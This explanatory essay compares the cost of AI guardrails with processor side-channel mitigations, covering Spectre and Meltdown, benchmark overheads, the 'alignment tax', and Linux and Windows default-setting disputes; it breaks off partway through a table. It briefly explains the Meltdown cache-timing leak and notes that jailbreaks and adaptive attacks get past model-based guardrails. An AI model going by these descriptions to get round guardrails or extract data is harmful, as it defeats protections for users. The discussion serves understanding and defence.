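# What happens to AI guardrails when they add delay and computing cost: lessons from processor side-channel protections

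## Two kinds of protection that cost something every time they run

An AI guardrail is a check on a model's inputs, outputs or actions that runs while the model is in use. A side-channel mitigation is a change in hardware, firmware or software that blocks or weakens attacks on a processor that infer secret data from by-products of computation, such as timing. The two guard against quite different dangers, but both take up time or computing on every use, whether or not anyone is attacking, and somebody can often decide to do without them. AI companies and their customers now face that decision, as processor makers, operating-system developers and cloud companies have since January 2018, when researchers published the Spectre and Meltdown attacks.

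### How a processor gives away a secret

A processor works much faster than the main memory it reads from. When a program's choice between two paths depends on a number that is still on its way from memory, the wait can last several hundred clock cycles. During the wait, a modern processor guesses which path the program will take, saves a checkpoint and runs the instructions on that path. It keeps the results if the guess was right, and otherwise discards them and returns to the checkpoint. This is called speculative execution. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018) note in *Spectre Attacks* that engineers had assumed a wrong guess could not harm security, because the processor undoes it.

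The processor does not undo everything. It keeps copies of recently used data in caches, which are small memories much faster than the main one, and data that a wrong guess brought into the cache stays there. A program cannot look inside the cache, but it can time a read, and a fast read means the data was already there. This timing is a side channel, a way to learn secret data from a by-product of computation. Side channels were an old subject by 2018. Since the late 1990s, researchers have extracted cryptographic keys from the power a device draws and even from the noise it makes.

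*Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example. The secret is a single byte, so it has 256 possible values. The attacker sets up an array of 256 memory pages, one for each value, and clears them all from the cache. The program then hits an error that should stop it, but the processor has already run ahead to the next instruction, which reads the page whose number equals the secret. The processor notices the error and discards the result, so the read has no visible effect on the program. The attacker then times a read of each page. When Lipp and colleagues ran this with a secret value of 84, only page 84 was fast to read.

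The instruction multiplies the secret by 4,096, the size of a page in bytes, so different values always point to different pages. This spacing also avoids false hits from processors fetching neighbouring data in advance, because that fetching stops at a page boundary. In this toy version, the program could have read the number anyway, but the real attack uses a number that the program has no right to see.

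### What Spectre and Meltdown showed

Meltdown let an ordinary program read the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system. Because the kernel typically has access to all physical memory, an attacker could also read other programs' data, including passwords, and on some cloud machines other customers' data. The attack did not depend on any software bug. Lipp and colleagues found the flaw in Intel processors going back to 2010.

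Spectre makes the processor mispredict what a correctly behaving program will do. For example, a program might check whether a number is in range before using it to look something up. The attacker sends valid numbers until the processor predicts that the check will pass, then sends one that is out of range. The processor acts on its prediction, reads memory it should not, and leaves a trace in the cache before it detects the error. Kocher and colleagues showed that this worked on chips from Intel and AMD and on phone processors built to ARM's design. They also wrote a program in JavaScript, the language web pages use, that read data from the memory of the browser running it.

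Meltdown and Spectre need different defences because they have different causes, and this affects performance. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses*, Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues classify these attacks by what triggers the discarded work. In Meltdown the trigger is a fault, and the chip does not enforce a protection boundary while it runs ahead. A new chip can close that hole by passing on a dummy value in place of the forbidden data. In Spectre the trigger is a wrong prediction, and much of a chip's speed comes from prediction. Canella and colleagues conclude that protecting against Spectre takes careful changes to hardware and software together. Some of those changes reduce prediction, so they tend to slow the machine down for as long as they are on.

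### What a guardrail is and where it can sit

A guardrail may be a fixed rule, such as a list of websites an AI system may visit, or a classifier, which is a model that labels text or an action as allowed or not allowed. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim et al., 2026) surveys defences for AI agents, which are models that act through tools, for instance by running commands or sending email. The survey divides guardrails by position. Input guardrails check what goes into the model, including the user's message and, for an agent, web pages and files where an attacker may have hidden instructions. Output guardrails check what comes out, whether an answer or an action that the agent proposes. Kim et al. judge that output guardrails add more overhead, since they have to wait for the model and usually have more content to process.

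Microsoft's documentation for its Foundry service is a little more specific, listing four points at which a guardrail can intervene: the user's input, an agent's call to a tool, the tool's response, and the final output. The two tool-related points apply only to agents, and Microsoft still labels them a preview. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* adds human approval. A developer can mark an action, such as cancelling a customer's order, as needing approval, and the agent then stops until a person approves or rejects it.

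A system that already checks text may still need to check actions separately. *AgentTrust* (2026), which proposes an action checker, uses the example of a command that deletes everything on a disk. A general content classifier judges that command partly by the words around it, and may miss the crucial fact that the deletion can't be reversed. Where a check is placed also affects how often it runs. In OpenAI's toolkit, an input guardrail runs only for the first agent in a chain, and an output guardrail only for the agent that writes the final answer. A developer who wants every tool call checked has to attach a check to each tool, and an agent that makes fifty calls will run fifty checks.

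Guardrails in this sense are separate from refusals trained into the model. Anthropic trains its model Claude to refuse questions about making biological or chemical weapons. Claude's refusals come from the same computation as its other answers, so they add no extra step, and an operator has no separate component to remove to save time. But users keep finding jailbreaks, which are inputs written to get around this training. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), a paper on rule-based guardrails for agents, argues more generally that training makes an unsafe action less likely but cannot guarantee against one. A rule enforced in ordinary code can give a guarantee, at least for the requirement that somebody wrote down.

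Not every guardrail comes with that assurance. Many are themselves models, and Kim et al. report that attackers who adapt to such detectors often get past them. But a separate check gives a second chance to catch what the first model let through, without retraining it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes such a system, with one classifier on the input and another on the output. The prototype held up well against people trying to break it. But it refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing, and Anthropic conceded that a system with those problems "might not be practical to deploy".

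### Delay, computing and attention

Overhead is the time or computing that a protection adds, as a percentage of what the unprotected system uses. If a reply takes 2 seconds without a check and 2.1 seconds with one, the time overhead is 5 percent. The same check's computing overhead could be much larger or smaller, and someone other than the person waiting for the reply may pay for it.

Users experience the delay, which engineers call latency. For a chatbot, it can mean the wait for the first word or for the whole answer. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a guardrail built for production use, sets a "transparency budget" that limits the check to a small fraction of the application's total processing time, so that users do not notice it. On that view, the acceptable delay depends on the application. A pause that would disrupt a conversation with a voice assistant could go unnoticed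 in a task that takes an agent ten minutes.

Whoever runs the system pays for the computing, and may pass the bill on. Delay and computing often rise together, but a designer can trade one for the other. OpenAI's toolkit lets a developer run an input check before the main model starts or alongside it. Running the check first makes the user wait for it, but a blocked request never reaches the expensive model. Running the two in parallel shortens the wait, but the main model does some unnecessary work whenever a request fails the check. OpenAI recommends the parallel setting "when lower latency matters more than avoiding speculative work". Processors also work speculatively, starting before they know whether the work is needed. In both cases, starting early can have effects that cannot be undone. For example, an agent may send an email before the check blocks the request, which is presumably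 why OpenAI recommends the blocking setting where starting early is too risky.

The attention a guardrail demands from people is harder to express as a percentage. An approval prompt uses almost no computing, yet it can hold up a task for as long as the person is away from the desk. Kim et al. warn that frequent prompts cause decision fatigue, and that people who don't understand what they are approving may approve it blindly. A tired reviewer may stop checking requests, so frequent prompts can weaken the protection itself, whereas a classifier still works when it is slow.

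A guardrail can also block a harmless request or action. Such a false refusal is a real problem for the user, and sometimes the one that annoys people most, but it is an error, not overhead. Processor mitigations have no close equivalent, because a correct program still produces its result under them, only more slowly.

### The "alignment tax"

AI safety researchers call the cost of making an AI system safe the *alignment tax*. Wiktionary traces the term to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano described it as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment", where alignment means that the AI robustly tries to do what the person wants. A page on the Alignment Forum, a research discussion site, presents a similar idea as a race between two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power, one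 of which takes care while the other cuts every corner. The proposition up for debate is that the careful project needs at least 50 percent more time or two more years, whichever is less.

LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* uses "tax" to cover developers' time, extra computing and lost performance as well as money. At one extreme, there is no tax, and nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe version. At the other, the tax is at its maximum and the safe version is useless, so the choice is between an unsafe system and none. The entry's editors expect reality to lie between the two.

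Alignment researcher Jan Leike defines three kinds of tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A development tax is the effort and money spent aligning a model, and a time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release. A performance tax is the drop in the finished model's performance compared with an unaligned one. Leike proposes measuring the performance tax by the extra computing the aligned model needs, at the time of use, to match the unaligned one. If it must always produce two answers and keep the better one to do so, it uses twice the computing, so the tax is 100 percent.

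The tax is not always positive. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) tested models on writing Python code after giving them a prompt that asked them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The small models did worse with the prompt, and the large ones did better. A separate guardrail is less likely to bring such a gain, because it always adds computation. It also costs money every time it runs, so a company can save by removing it at any point, whereas abandoning a safety method it has already paid to develop saves nothing further.

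Leike expects strong competitive pressure to reduce this kind of overhead. Customers can easily switch between companies' models, so even a 10 percent tax might be prohibitive. Leike's example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with more conservative safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption. Leike cautions against relying on this correlation because the products also differed in other ways.

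### Who keeps it on?

It is hard to get people to keep a protection on when it slows the machine on every use and its benefit is rarely visible. The lack of visible benefit is much of the problem. If nobody attacks, the only difference users see is that the protected machine is slower. With Spectre and Meltdown, the benefit is hard to see even during an attack, because the attacker only reads data. Hastings and Sethumadhavan (2020), in *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security*, describe these attacks as essentially silent to the user. They argue that hardware security already has technical solutions, and that problems persist because everyone involved tries to avoid paying for them. Vendors that add protections lose sales to faster, less secure rivals. Users bear what the paper calls an "always-on cost", and those who disable protections free-ride on the efforts of everyone else.

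Much then depends on the default, the setting that applies when nobody chooses. A protection is opt-out if it starts on and opt-in if it starts off. Linux kernel documentation's *Spectre Side Channels* describes both kinds. On vulnerable processors, the kernel automatically turns on its main protection against one form of Spectre, and an administrator can switch it off with a start-up option. A program can also request further protection against other programs, though according to the documentation it will then run slower. AI products also differ in their defaults. Microsoft applies its guardrail system, with some exceptions, to all the Foundry models that Azure sells, while developers using OpenAI's toolkit for building agents have to add the guardrails themselves.

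Processors are a useful precedent because people have been making these choices about them for almost nine years, and much of the evidence is public. Several competing chip makers had to respond to the same attacks. Linux developers work in the open, so anyone can read which protections they turned on, which they left to the user and which switches they provided. Administrators can check a status file on each machine to see whether the protections are active. Researchers have kept finding new variants, some of which got round earlier fixes, so chip makers and developers have had to revisit their choices repeatedly. AI guardrails have no comparable record yet. Anthropic published its classifier system only in February 2025, and checks on agents' tool calls are newer.

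## What the first processor protections did and what they cost

To read a file or send data over a network, a program makes a request to the kernel, called a system call. The processor switches from the program's code to the kernel's and then back. It also enters the kernel when a device needs attention (an interrupt) or when a program hits an error (an exception). Most of the early protections add a little work at these crossings, because the attacks carry data over the boundary between one piece of software and another. Behrens (2022), in *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*, traced slowdowns to individual protections and found that the size of a slowdown depends largely on which boundaries a program crosses. The exception is turning off simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which lets one processor core run two threads at once. This adds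 no work at crossings but reduces the machine's capacity.

### Separate page tables for kernel and user code

Every program has its own set of memory addresses, and the processor uses page tables to translate them into locations in physical memory. Before 2018, a program's page tables on Linux also covered the kernel's memory, which the processor was supposed to stop the program from reading. This let the processor enter the kernel without changing tables, but it also left the kernel's memory exposed to the Meltdown attack.

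Page-table isolation gives each program two sets of page tables. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Page Table Isolation (PTI)*, the set used while the program runs leaves out all of the kernel except the small part needed to enter and exit it. The kernel switches to the full set on a system call, interrupt or exception, and switches back before the program resumes. Each switch takes on the order of a hundred clock cycles.

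Switching tables can also slow a program afterward. The processor keeps recent address translations in a small cache, the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). On older chips, every switch empties the TLB, and the processor has to look the translations up again. Chips with a feature called PCID can keep the translations for both sets of tables in the TLB, which avoids most of these repeated lookups. The same protection can therefore slow programs much more on one chip than on another, and the slowdown can be greater for programs that access a lot of memory.

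*KPTI/IBRS/Retpoline Microbenchmarks*, from early 2018, reports timings by engineers at the German cloud provider Open Telekom Cloud for a system call that does almost nothing, so nearly all of its time is spent crossing into the kernel and back. The call took 45 nanoseconds on then-recent Linux versions without protection, and isolation added about 150. Chartre (2020), in *x86/pti*, a message to the Linux developers' mailing list, reports a similar increase, from 0.08 to 0.20 microseconds, or 150 percent. But Chartre, an engineer at Oracle, pointed out that this is a very extreme case. If the kernel has 2 microseconds of real work to do, the same 0.12 microseconds adds only 6 percent.

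### Firmware controls on branch prediction

Spectre variant 2 exploits indirect branches, which are jumps whose destination the program computes as it runs. An attacker can train the processor to predict the wrong destination, so the kernel briefly runs instructions at an address the attacker chooses.

Intel responded with a firmware update that gave operating systems new controls over the predictor. One, indirect branch restricted speculation (IBRS), prevents a program from influencing the processor's predictions in the kernel. On the chips of the time, the kernel had to set IBRS on every entry and reset it on every exit. Another, a barrier called IBPB, prevents one program from influencing predictions for the next when the processor switches between them.

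In Open Telekom Cloud's test, IBRS added more than 600 nanoseconds to each system call, about four times as much as page-table isolation. With both protections on, a call that had taken 45 to 90 nanoseconds took 820 to 960. The barrier made little difference in this test. Intel also had to withdraw the first version of the firmware for many chips, and Linux developers turned to retpoline, a software technique that added only about 15 nanoseconds.

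Microsoft saw the same pattern on Windows. Its *Understanding the performance impact of Spectre and Meltdown mitigations on Windows Systems*, published within a week of the disclosure in January 2018, described the Meltdown fix's performance impact as "minimal" and attributed the slowdowns to the fix for Spectre variant 2.

### Clearing buffers

In May 2019, Intel disclosed another family of flaws, microarchitectural data sampling (MDS). Each core has small internal buffers that hold data on its way to or from memory, and old data stays in them until something overwrites it. An attacker's program can trigger a faulty read that picks up this old data, which may belong to the kernel or another program.

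The fix was to clear the buffers before untrusted code could read the data left in them. Linux kernel documentation's *Microarchitectural Data Sampling (MDS) mitigation* describes how an Intel firmware update makes VERW, an obsolete processor instruction, also clear the buffers. The kernel runs VERW just before returning to a program. The processor always passes through the kernel when switching programs, so this covers those switches too, but the kernel also clears the buffers after an ordinary system call, when the same program continues. A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, clears them before it hands the processor to a virtual machine.

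A hypervisor can also flush a core's whole first-level data cache before a guest runs, to defend against Foreshadow, an attack from 2018. If it does, it can skip the separate buffer clearing. But Bowen and Lupo (2020) note in *The Performance Cost of Software-based Security Mitigations* that the processor then has to fetch the guest's data back into the cache, which slows the guest even after the flush is over.

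Phoronix's *The Performance Impact Of MDS / Zombieload* (2019) tested buffer clearing alone, with SMT left on, on four Intel processors. A test of network sockets ran several percent slower. Memory allocation and database reads also slowed, though the effect on input and output was smaller than that of some earlier fixes. The clearest change was in switching between programs, which became much slower from Linux 5.2 onwards, as Phoronix's *The Disappointing Direction Of Linux Performance From 4.16 To 5.4 Kernels* shows.

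### Turning off SMT

Clearing the buffers when the processor crosses a security boundary does not stop an attacker whose code is running on the same core at the same time. With SMT, which Intel calls Hyper-Threading, two threads run on one core at once and share some of those buffers, so one can pick up data the other has just left there. For most of the MDS flaws, full protection required turning SMT off.

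How much disabling SMT slows a machine depends on how many threads it has to run. SMT gets extra work out of a core by letting a second thread use the parts that the first leaves idle. A computer with fewer busy threads than cores hardly needs this, but a program that renders images may keep every thread busy. TechSpot (2019) measured a 24 percent drop in the Cinebench R20 rendering benchmark when it disabled Hyper-Threading on a six-core Core i7-8700K. Apple's *How to enable full mitigation for Microarchitectural Data Sampling (MDS) vulnerabilities* reports losses of up to 40 percent in tests that included multithreaded work, though that figure also includes the effect of buffer clearing. Apple left the full protection off by default and suggested it for people at heightened risk.

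Intel reported a much smaller slowdown than Apple did. According to TechPowerUp, a Core i9-9900K with the fixes installed and Hyper-Threading off performed within 2 percent of an unprotected one in a selection of desktop tests. Intel picked the tests, and the chip's eight cores are plenty for most desktop work. The two companies' figures can both be right, because Apple gave a worst case and Intel gave something closer to a typical one.

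### Why the cost depends on the workload

For the protections that act at crossings, a simple formula gives a first estimate:

*overhead = crossings per second × added time per crossing*

Suppose a program makes 100,000 system calls a second on one core, and protection adds 0.5 microseconds to each. That adds 0.05 seconds of work to every second of the original running time, an overhead of 5 percent of a core. The overhead would be 0.05 percent at 1,000 calls a second, which is too little to notice, and 50 percent at a million. Half a microsecond is realistic for early 2018. In Open Telekom Cloud's test, page-table isolation added less than that and IBRS added more.

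Programs differ widely in how much they use the kernel. Ren, Rodrigues and colleagues (2019), in *An Analysis of Performance Evolution of Linux's Core Operations*, measured the share of time that several common workloads spend there. It was 3 percent for a small job in Spark (a system for processing large datasets), 7 percent for compiling the Linux kernel, 17 percent for the database PostgreSQL, 29 percent for web browsing, and 41 percent for Redis (a data store that answers huge numbers of tiny requests). These shares are only a rough guide to how much the protections slow each program, because a long call into the kernel takes no more time to protect than a short one. Still, they help explain why no single percentage could describe everyone's slowdown.

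Brendan Gregg, a performance engineer at Netflix, did the most careful early study of page-table isolation. *KPTI/KAISER Meltdown Initial Performance Regressions* (Gregg, 2018) describes a small test program that repeatedly makes a fast system call, with an adjustable amount of ordinary computing between calls. Gregg varied the rate from a few thousand to more than a million calls a second on each processor and compared the results with isolation on and off. A second version of the program also read through 100 megabytes of memory between calls.

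The losses ranged from 1 percent to over 800 percent. At the worst point, on a system without PCID, the processor was looking up address translations during half of its cycles. That case is artificial, but memory use also increased the loss at modest call rates. With 5,000 calls a second and the 100 megabytes to read, the loss on older Linux versions was about 2.1 percent, compared with something like 0.1 percent predicted from the Open Telekom Cloud crossing times. For a 2.1 percent loss, the protection would have to add about 4 microseconds per call, and most of that must come after the crossing, while the program refills the cache of translations. The "added time per crossing" in the formula therefore varies with the program and the chip. With PCID, the loss in this test fell to about 0.5 percent. When Gregg also used larger memory pages, which need fewer translations, the program ran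 3 percent faster than before the fix.

Gregg then checked the curves against more realistic programs. For a test of the database MySQL, the curves predicted a loss of about 4 percent, and the measured loss was 5 percent. For an application under a stress test, with 210,000 system calls a second on each processor, they predicted a loss of less than 12 percent, but the measured loss was 25 percent. Gregg guessed that this application depended more heavily on the translation cache than the test program did. Estimates can thus be off by a factor of two where the slowdown is largest, so heavy users have to measure it.

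Many of Netflix's services made fewer than 10,000 system calls a second on each processor, and Gregg expected overheads of 0.1 to 6 percent across the company's cloud systems, falling below 2 percent after tuning. These figures cover only isolation. Firmware, hypervisor changes and the compiler changes for Spectre could each add more overhead.

### What the benchmark suites found

In March 2019, Phoronix, a website that covers Linux hardware, tested the protections together in *The Current Spectre / Meltdown Mitigation Overhead Benchmarks On Linux 5.0*. It ran 57 benchmarks on three desktop machines, first with the default protections and then with as many as possible switched off. Based on the geometric mean of all the results, the protections slowed an Intel Core i9 by about 13 percent, a Core i7 by 17 percent and an AMD Ryzen 7 by 3 percent. AMD's chips do not have the Meltdown flaw, so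 Linux did not use page-table isolation on the AMD machine.

The site's founder, Larabel, published the raw results in *Linux 5.0 Spectre Meltdown Benchmarks Intel/AMD*, and they vary a good deal more than those means. The table shows how the results of five tests changed when the default protections were on.

| Test | Core i9 | Core i7 | Ryzen 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to switch between programs | +241% | +258% | 0% |
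| Network messages per second | −16% | −22% | −4% |
| Web pages served per second (Nginx) | −22% | −18% | −9% |
| Database reads per second (PostgreSQL) | −4% | −6% | −1% |
| Time to compile the Linux kernel | +1% | +1% | +1% |

Compiling software on the Core i7 would have taken about a second longer for a job of a minute and a half. On the same machine, a web server lost almost a fifth of its capacity. Some of the network tests ran both ends of the connection on one computer, which removes outside noise but also removes real network delays that might have hidden part of the loss.

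Phoronix tested again in May 2019, after buffer clearing was introduced, and found an average performance loss of about 16 percent on Intel machines and 3 percent on AMD ones, with SMT still on. The machines and tests were not the same as in March, so subtracting one average from the other does not give the slowdown from buffer clearing.

Bowen and Lupo, at California Polytechnic State University, got much smaller numbers. They ran more than forty tests in virtual machines on an Intel desktop chip, and the average difference between the default protections and none was about 2.5 to 5 percent. Nearly as many tests did better with the protections on as with them off, which suggests that many of the differences were noise. An unplanned update to the host computer partway through the work also made the comparison less reliable. But the choice of tests probably affected the averages more. Bowen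 and Lupo's suite included a lot of scientific arithmetic, video encoding and image rendering, which seldom involve the kernel, whereas Phoronix had picked many tests of networking and the operating system.

### Who noticed

In January 2018, Microsoft had already divided users into groups. On PCs from 2016 or later running Windows 10, it reported single-digit slowdowns and expected most people not to notice, because the differences came to milliseconds. It expected some users to notice on older PCs with Windows 10, and most to notice on older PCs with Windows 7 or 8, which cross into the kernel more often, partly because they draw all their fonts there. It expected a more significant slowdown on servers running programs with heavy input and output. Microsoft gave no measurements, though it promised to publish some, but the order of the groups fits the formula.

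A year later, The Daily Swig's *Chip-level vulnerability issues restricted to high-end workloads* (2019) asked several experts whether the feared slowdown had happened. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, doubted it and thought most users would have seen little if any difference. Daniel Gruss and Werner Haas, who had worked on separate teams that discovered Meltdown, broadly agreed. Haas's company had found no significant change on its own machines, including its servers.

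In the same article, by contrast, Daniel Ayers, a security consultant, reported losses on virtualised Intel servers "closer to 30% than 5%", worst where fast network cards caused frequent switches. He had seen cloud providers turn protections off because their systems would not work otherwise. This is one consultant's experience, without published data, but it is hard to dismiss because Gregg measured a 25 percent loss on a busy application from isolation alone. Haas also thought cloud providers had probably been affected most, and said that customers with strict security needs "suffer a lot" because of Hyper-Threading.

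These accounts do not really conflict. "Most users noticed little" refers to the number of people, and most people own a PC or a phone that sits idle for much of the day. A few companies run a large share of the world's servers, but they count as only a few users.

An average over benchmarks hides the slowdown for heavy users in a similar way. If nine of ten programs are unaffected and the tenth takes twice as long, the geometric mean of the ten running times rises by only about 7 percent. Yet the users of the nine programs lose nothing, while the user of the tenth needs twice as many machines. Larabel's results were less extreme, but a company whose web servers behaved like the Core i9 would still have needed about 28 percent more of them to handle the same peak traffic.

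The company in that position had the strongest reason to switch a protection off. It could measure the gain and would save money on every server, whereas the owner of a home PC would save only milliseconds. The risk depended on whose code the company ran. Microsoft told administrators that they needed the extra protections inside a Windows Server system only if that system ran untrusted code, and advised them to weigh security against speed for each server. For a database server that ran only its owner's software, the saving could be large and the added danger fairly small. A cloud provider renting the same hardware to strangers could save just as much, but the attacks could expose its customers' data.

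## How developers and vendors chose the defaults

The same version of Linux or Windows may be installed on a home PC, a company's database server or a cloud machine running strangers' code. Its developers have to choose a default setting for each protection without knowing which kind of machine it will run on, and many owners never change that setting. In November 2018, Linux developers argued publicly about how to choose defaults after a protection they had turned on for everyone halved the speed of some programs.

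### The STIBP dispute

Spectre variant 2 relies on training the processor's branch predictor. The IBPB barrier protects programs that take turns on a core, but with SMT two programs share the predictor at the same time, so one can keep training it while the other runs. To close this gap, Intel added single thread indirect branch predictors (STIBP), a processor mode meant to stop one thread from controlling the other's predictions.

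Jiri Kosina, a developer at the Linux company SUSE, wrote the patch that made Linux use STIBP. Kosina's *x86/speculation* (2018) kept STIBP on all the time for vulnerable processors with SMT active, unless the administrator had changed the default Spectre settings. Developers merged the patch into Linux 4.20, then still in development. As Corbet recounts in *Taming STIBP* (2018), they also copied it into four stable series, the released versions that receive only fixes. Someone running Linux 4.19 on a production server therefore got STIBP in a routine update.

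Many programs slowed down, as Phoronix first reported. On November 18, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say over the kernel, proposed removing the patch. In *STIBP by default.. Revert?*, Torvalds (2018) complained that nobody in the discussion had mentioned how much the patch would slow programs down. He argued that if some workloads lost 50 percent of their speed, it was apparently better to turn SMT off altogether, as the people who really cared about security had already done. He wanted a default that "doesn't kill performance", a single warning, and a switch for "the crazy people" who would accept the slowdown.

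Turning SMT off seems to have slowed systems less in the worst cases, since Apple's highest figure for the slowdown was 40 percent. STIBP could slow them more because, on the processors of the time, it did not really divide the predictor between the two threads. According to Torvalds, whom Corbet quotes, it switched off indirect branch prediction entirely and was in practice a "go really slow" mode. When a reader of Corbet's article wondered why Intel would offer it, another replied that a processor with its own protection against the attack might support STIBP with negligible slowdown.

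Kosina answered Torvalds the same day. Kosina's own benchmarks were too noisy to be conclusive, but Kosina had read of performance losses between 3 and 20 percent. The danger still seemed practical to Kosina, who had seen demonstrations in which JavaScript in one browser tab attacked private data in another. Those demonstrations did not involve two threads on one core, but Kosina doubted that this mattered much. A server that handles different customers' requests in separate threads might also be exposed, though an attacker would need suitable code to exist in the server already.

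Kosina also thought that making STIBP optional would be inconsistent, because the kernel already protected programs that took turns on a core and would now leave them open to the same kind of attack when they ran on it at the same time. For about a year, Intel had given people who wanted this protection neither a patch nor guidance, so Kosina had submitted a patch. Removing it would leave those people no option except turning SMT off, which might slow some workloads even more. But Kosina supported merging patches that Tim Chen, a developer at Intel, was working on to apply STIBP to far fewer programs.

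Torvalds still objected that the patch did nothing for people who had turned SMT off, while others might suddenly lose a lot of speed: "You penalize the people who don't even want it and don't care." He considered the attack far more theoretical than Meltdown and asked whether anyone had seen a realistic one against normal users. If JavaScript was the problem, he argued, browser developers should fix it, and the kernel should not slow everything down for them.

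Kosina and Torvalds disagreed partly about what to assume about users who had not changed any settings. Kosina pointed out that people who did not care about this kind of Spectre attack could switch the protections off, and had probably done so. Torvalds replied that normal people had not followed the subject and just wanted to get their work done. But people who have not followed the subject also cannot weigh the risk, and they most need a sensible default. Torvalds's argument therefore depends on the attack being unlikely. Neither developer had good evidence of how likely it was, while the slowdown was easy to measure.

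### The L1TF precedent

Torvalds asked for "the same logic as for L1TF". L1 terminal fault (L1TF) is Intel's name for the flaw behind the Foreshadow attack, which Linux developers had dealt with three months earlier. A malicious virtual machine can use it to read data in a core's first-level cache, including data left by the hypervisor or another virtual machine. Flushing the cache removes that data but does not stop another thread on the same core from adding more, so full protection usually also requires turning SMT off.

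Linux kernel documentation's *L1TF* describes a default that stops short of full protection. The kernel always protects itself against ordinary programs by altering the page-table entries that the attack uses, and this cannot be turned off. Before entering a virtual machine, it flushes the cache only if the code that just ran could have left data there that would interest an attacker. This means fewer flushes, but the host's memory layout may still leak to a virtual machine. SMT stays on, and the hypervisor prints a warning when the first virtual machine is started in a potentially insecure configuration. Administrators can choose a "full" setting instead, which turns SMT off and flushes the cache every time.

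The documentation gives four reasons for leaving SMT on:

- Turning it off by force can break existing setups, especially where updates install themselves.
- An ordinary user who runs an untrusted virtual machine already risks other malware inside it, such as a program that sends spam, and L1TF adds little to that.
- As far as anyone knows, JavaScript cannot exploit the flaw, because it has no control over page-table entries.
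- Cloud administrators have to assess the risk for their own machines, and the kernel cannot choose a sensible setting for them.

Kosina objected that the L1TF decision concerned isolation between virtual machines, which only some users need, while STIBP concerned isolation between ordinary programs, which nearly everyone relies on. The documentation partly supports this objection. Its third reason includes the qualification that the default might be different if JavaScript could exploit L1TF and no other mitigation were possible. Kosina believed that JavaScript could exploit Spectre variant 2, though Torvalds could still reply that browsers could mitigate it. L1TF was therefore a weaker precedent for STIBP than Torvalds suggested, unless browser developers provided that mitigation.

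Ingo Molnar (2018), another senior kernel developer, agreed with Torvalds the next day and called the lack of performance figures an oversight. He announced that any patch enabling a mitigation would from then on have to include performance measurements in its description. Developers had understood this as an unwritten rule, but Kosina's patch "flew in under the radar". A written rule lets developers see the slowdown before a protection becomes a default. But the figures depend on the choice of tests, and the benchmarks Kosina ran had shown nothing conclusive.

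According to Corbet, Arjan van de Ven of Intel told the other developers that both Intel and AMD recommended against turning STIBP on by default. Intel had apparently not published that recommendation, so Kosina's complaint about the lack of guidance was fair.

### Protection on request

Developers removed the patch from three of the four stable series within days. It stayed in Linux 4.18 because that series was no longer getting updates, and anyone who remained on its last version kept the slowdown. For 4.20, they replaced it with 28 patches that Thomas Gleixner assembled from several developers' work.

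In *x86/speculation*, Gleixner (2018) made STIBP available to any program that requests it through a system call. Another patch in the set turned it on automatically for programs in a seccomp sandbox, which restricts their system calls. Developers often use such sandboxes for code they trust less. Other programs ran without STIBP unless an administrator turned it on for the whole machine. The new code went into the kernel in early December 2018, and Phoronix reported in *Reworked STIBP Code Lands In Linux 4.20 To Fix The Performance* that performance returned to normal.

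The outcome was close to the alternative Kosina had suggested. The kernel has little information about which programs trust each other, so it cannot easily determine where the protection is worth the slowdown. Leaving the decision to each program's author avoids this problem, because the author often can tell. But it relies on many authors knowing about the attack and choosing to accept a slowdown.

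Two years later, Andrea Arcangeli of Red Hat proposed dropping the automatic protection for sandboxed programs too. Arcangeli (2020) argued in *x86* that the discovery of the MDS flaws had made STIBP "window dressing". With SMT on, a sandboxed program could use MDS to steal data from other programs and the kernel, even with STIBP on. With SMT off, there was no neighbouring thread for STIBP to guard against. Arcangeli therefore argued that slowing down every sandbox achieved very little.

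The proposal also covered the protection against speculative store bypass, another flaw from 2018, in which a processor reads a memory location before an earlier write to it has finished. Sandboxed programs got this protection automatically too, but Arcangeli's account of who used it gives little reason to rely on program authors to request protection. OpenJDK, which runs Java code, had the most reason to want it. Its developers declined to request it because they thought they could not keep secrets safe from other code within the same program. Arcangeli partly disagreed. Common tools for running containers, which are isolated packages of software, had already opted out of the automatic protections, so the default no longer affected what Arcangeli called the biggest user of these sandboxes.

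Arcangeli wrote that the default reduced security in the cloud. When a virtual machine started a sandboxed program, its kernel wrote to the processor's speculation controls, and every later switch back to the hypervisor took longer. Most public cloud providers avoided the slowdown by hiding the controls from their customers. This also removed the IBPB barrier, which uses the same controls but would not have caused that delay. Google's cloud left the controls available and had the slower switches. Arcangeli was arguing for a change, and his message gives no measurements to support these claims. Still, his account shows how a default that adds delay can lead other companies to remove more than the part that causes it.

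Linux developers accepted the change for version 5.16, a year after Arcangeli proposed it. Kees Cook, who maintains the sandbox code, explained in the Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'seccomp-v5.16-rc1'* that owners had had enough time to adjust their systems. Not everyone thought they had done so. In October 2022, a colleague asked Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, to bring the new, weaker default to its long-term releases, which many businesses run for years. In *NACK*, Cascardo (2022), one of Canonical's kernel developers, refused to rush it. A list of the programs on those releases that correctly opted in or out did not include two of Ubuntu's own tools for running isolated software. The newest Ubuntu release already had the weaker default, but owners of the older ones had chosen them for stability, and an update would quietly remove a protection from systems already in use.

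### Microsoft's split between desktops and servers

Torvalds had to choose one default for every kind of machine, but Microsoft sells separate desktop and server editions of Windows and could give each its own default. The table compares the defaults listed in *KB4073119*, Microsoft's support page for desktop Windows, with those in *KB4072698*, the counterpart for servers.

| Vulnerability | Desktop Windows | Windows Server 2019 and 2022 | Windows Server 2016 and earlier |
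|---|---|---|---|
| Spectre variant 1 | On, no off switch | On, no off switch | On, no off switch |
| Spectre variant 2 | On | Off | Off |
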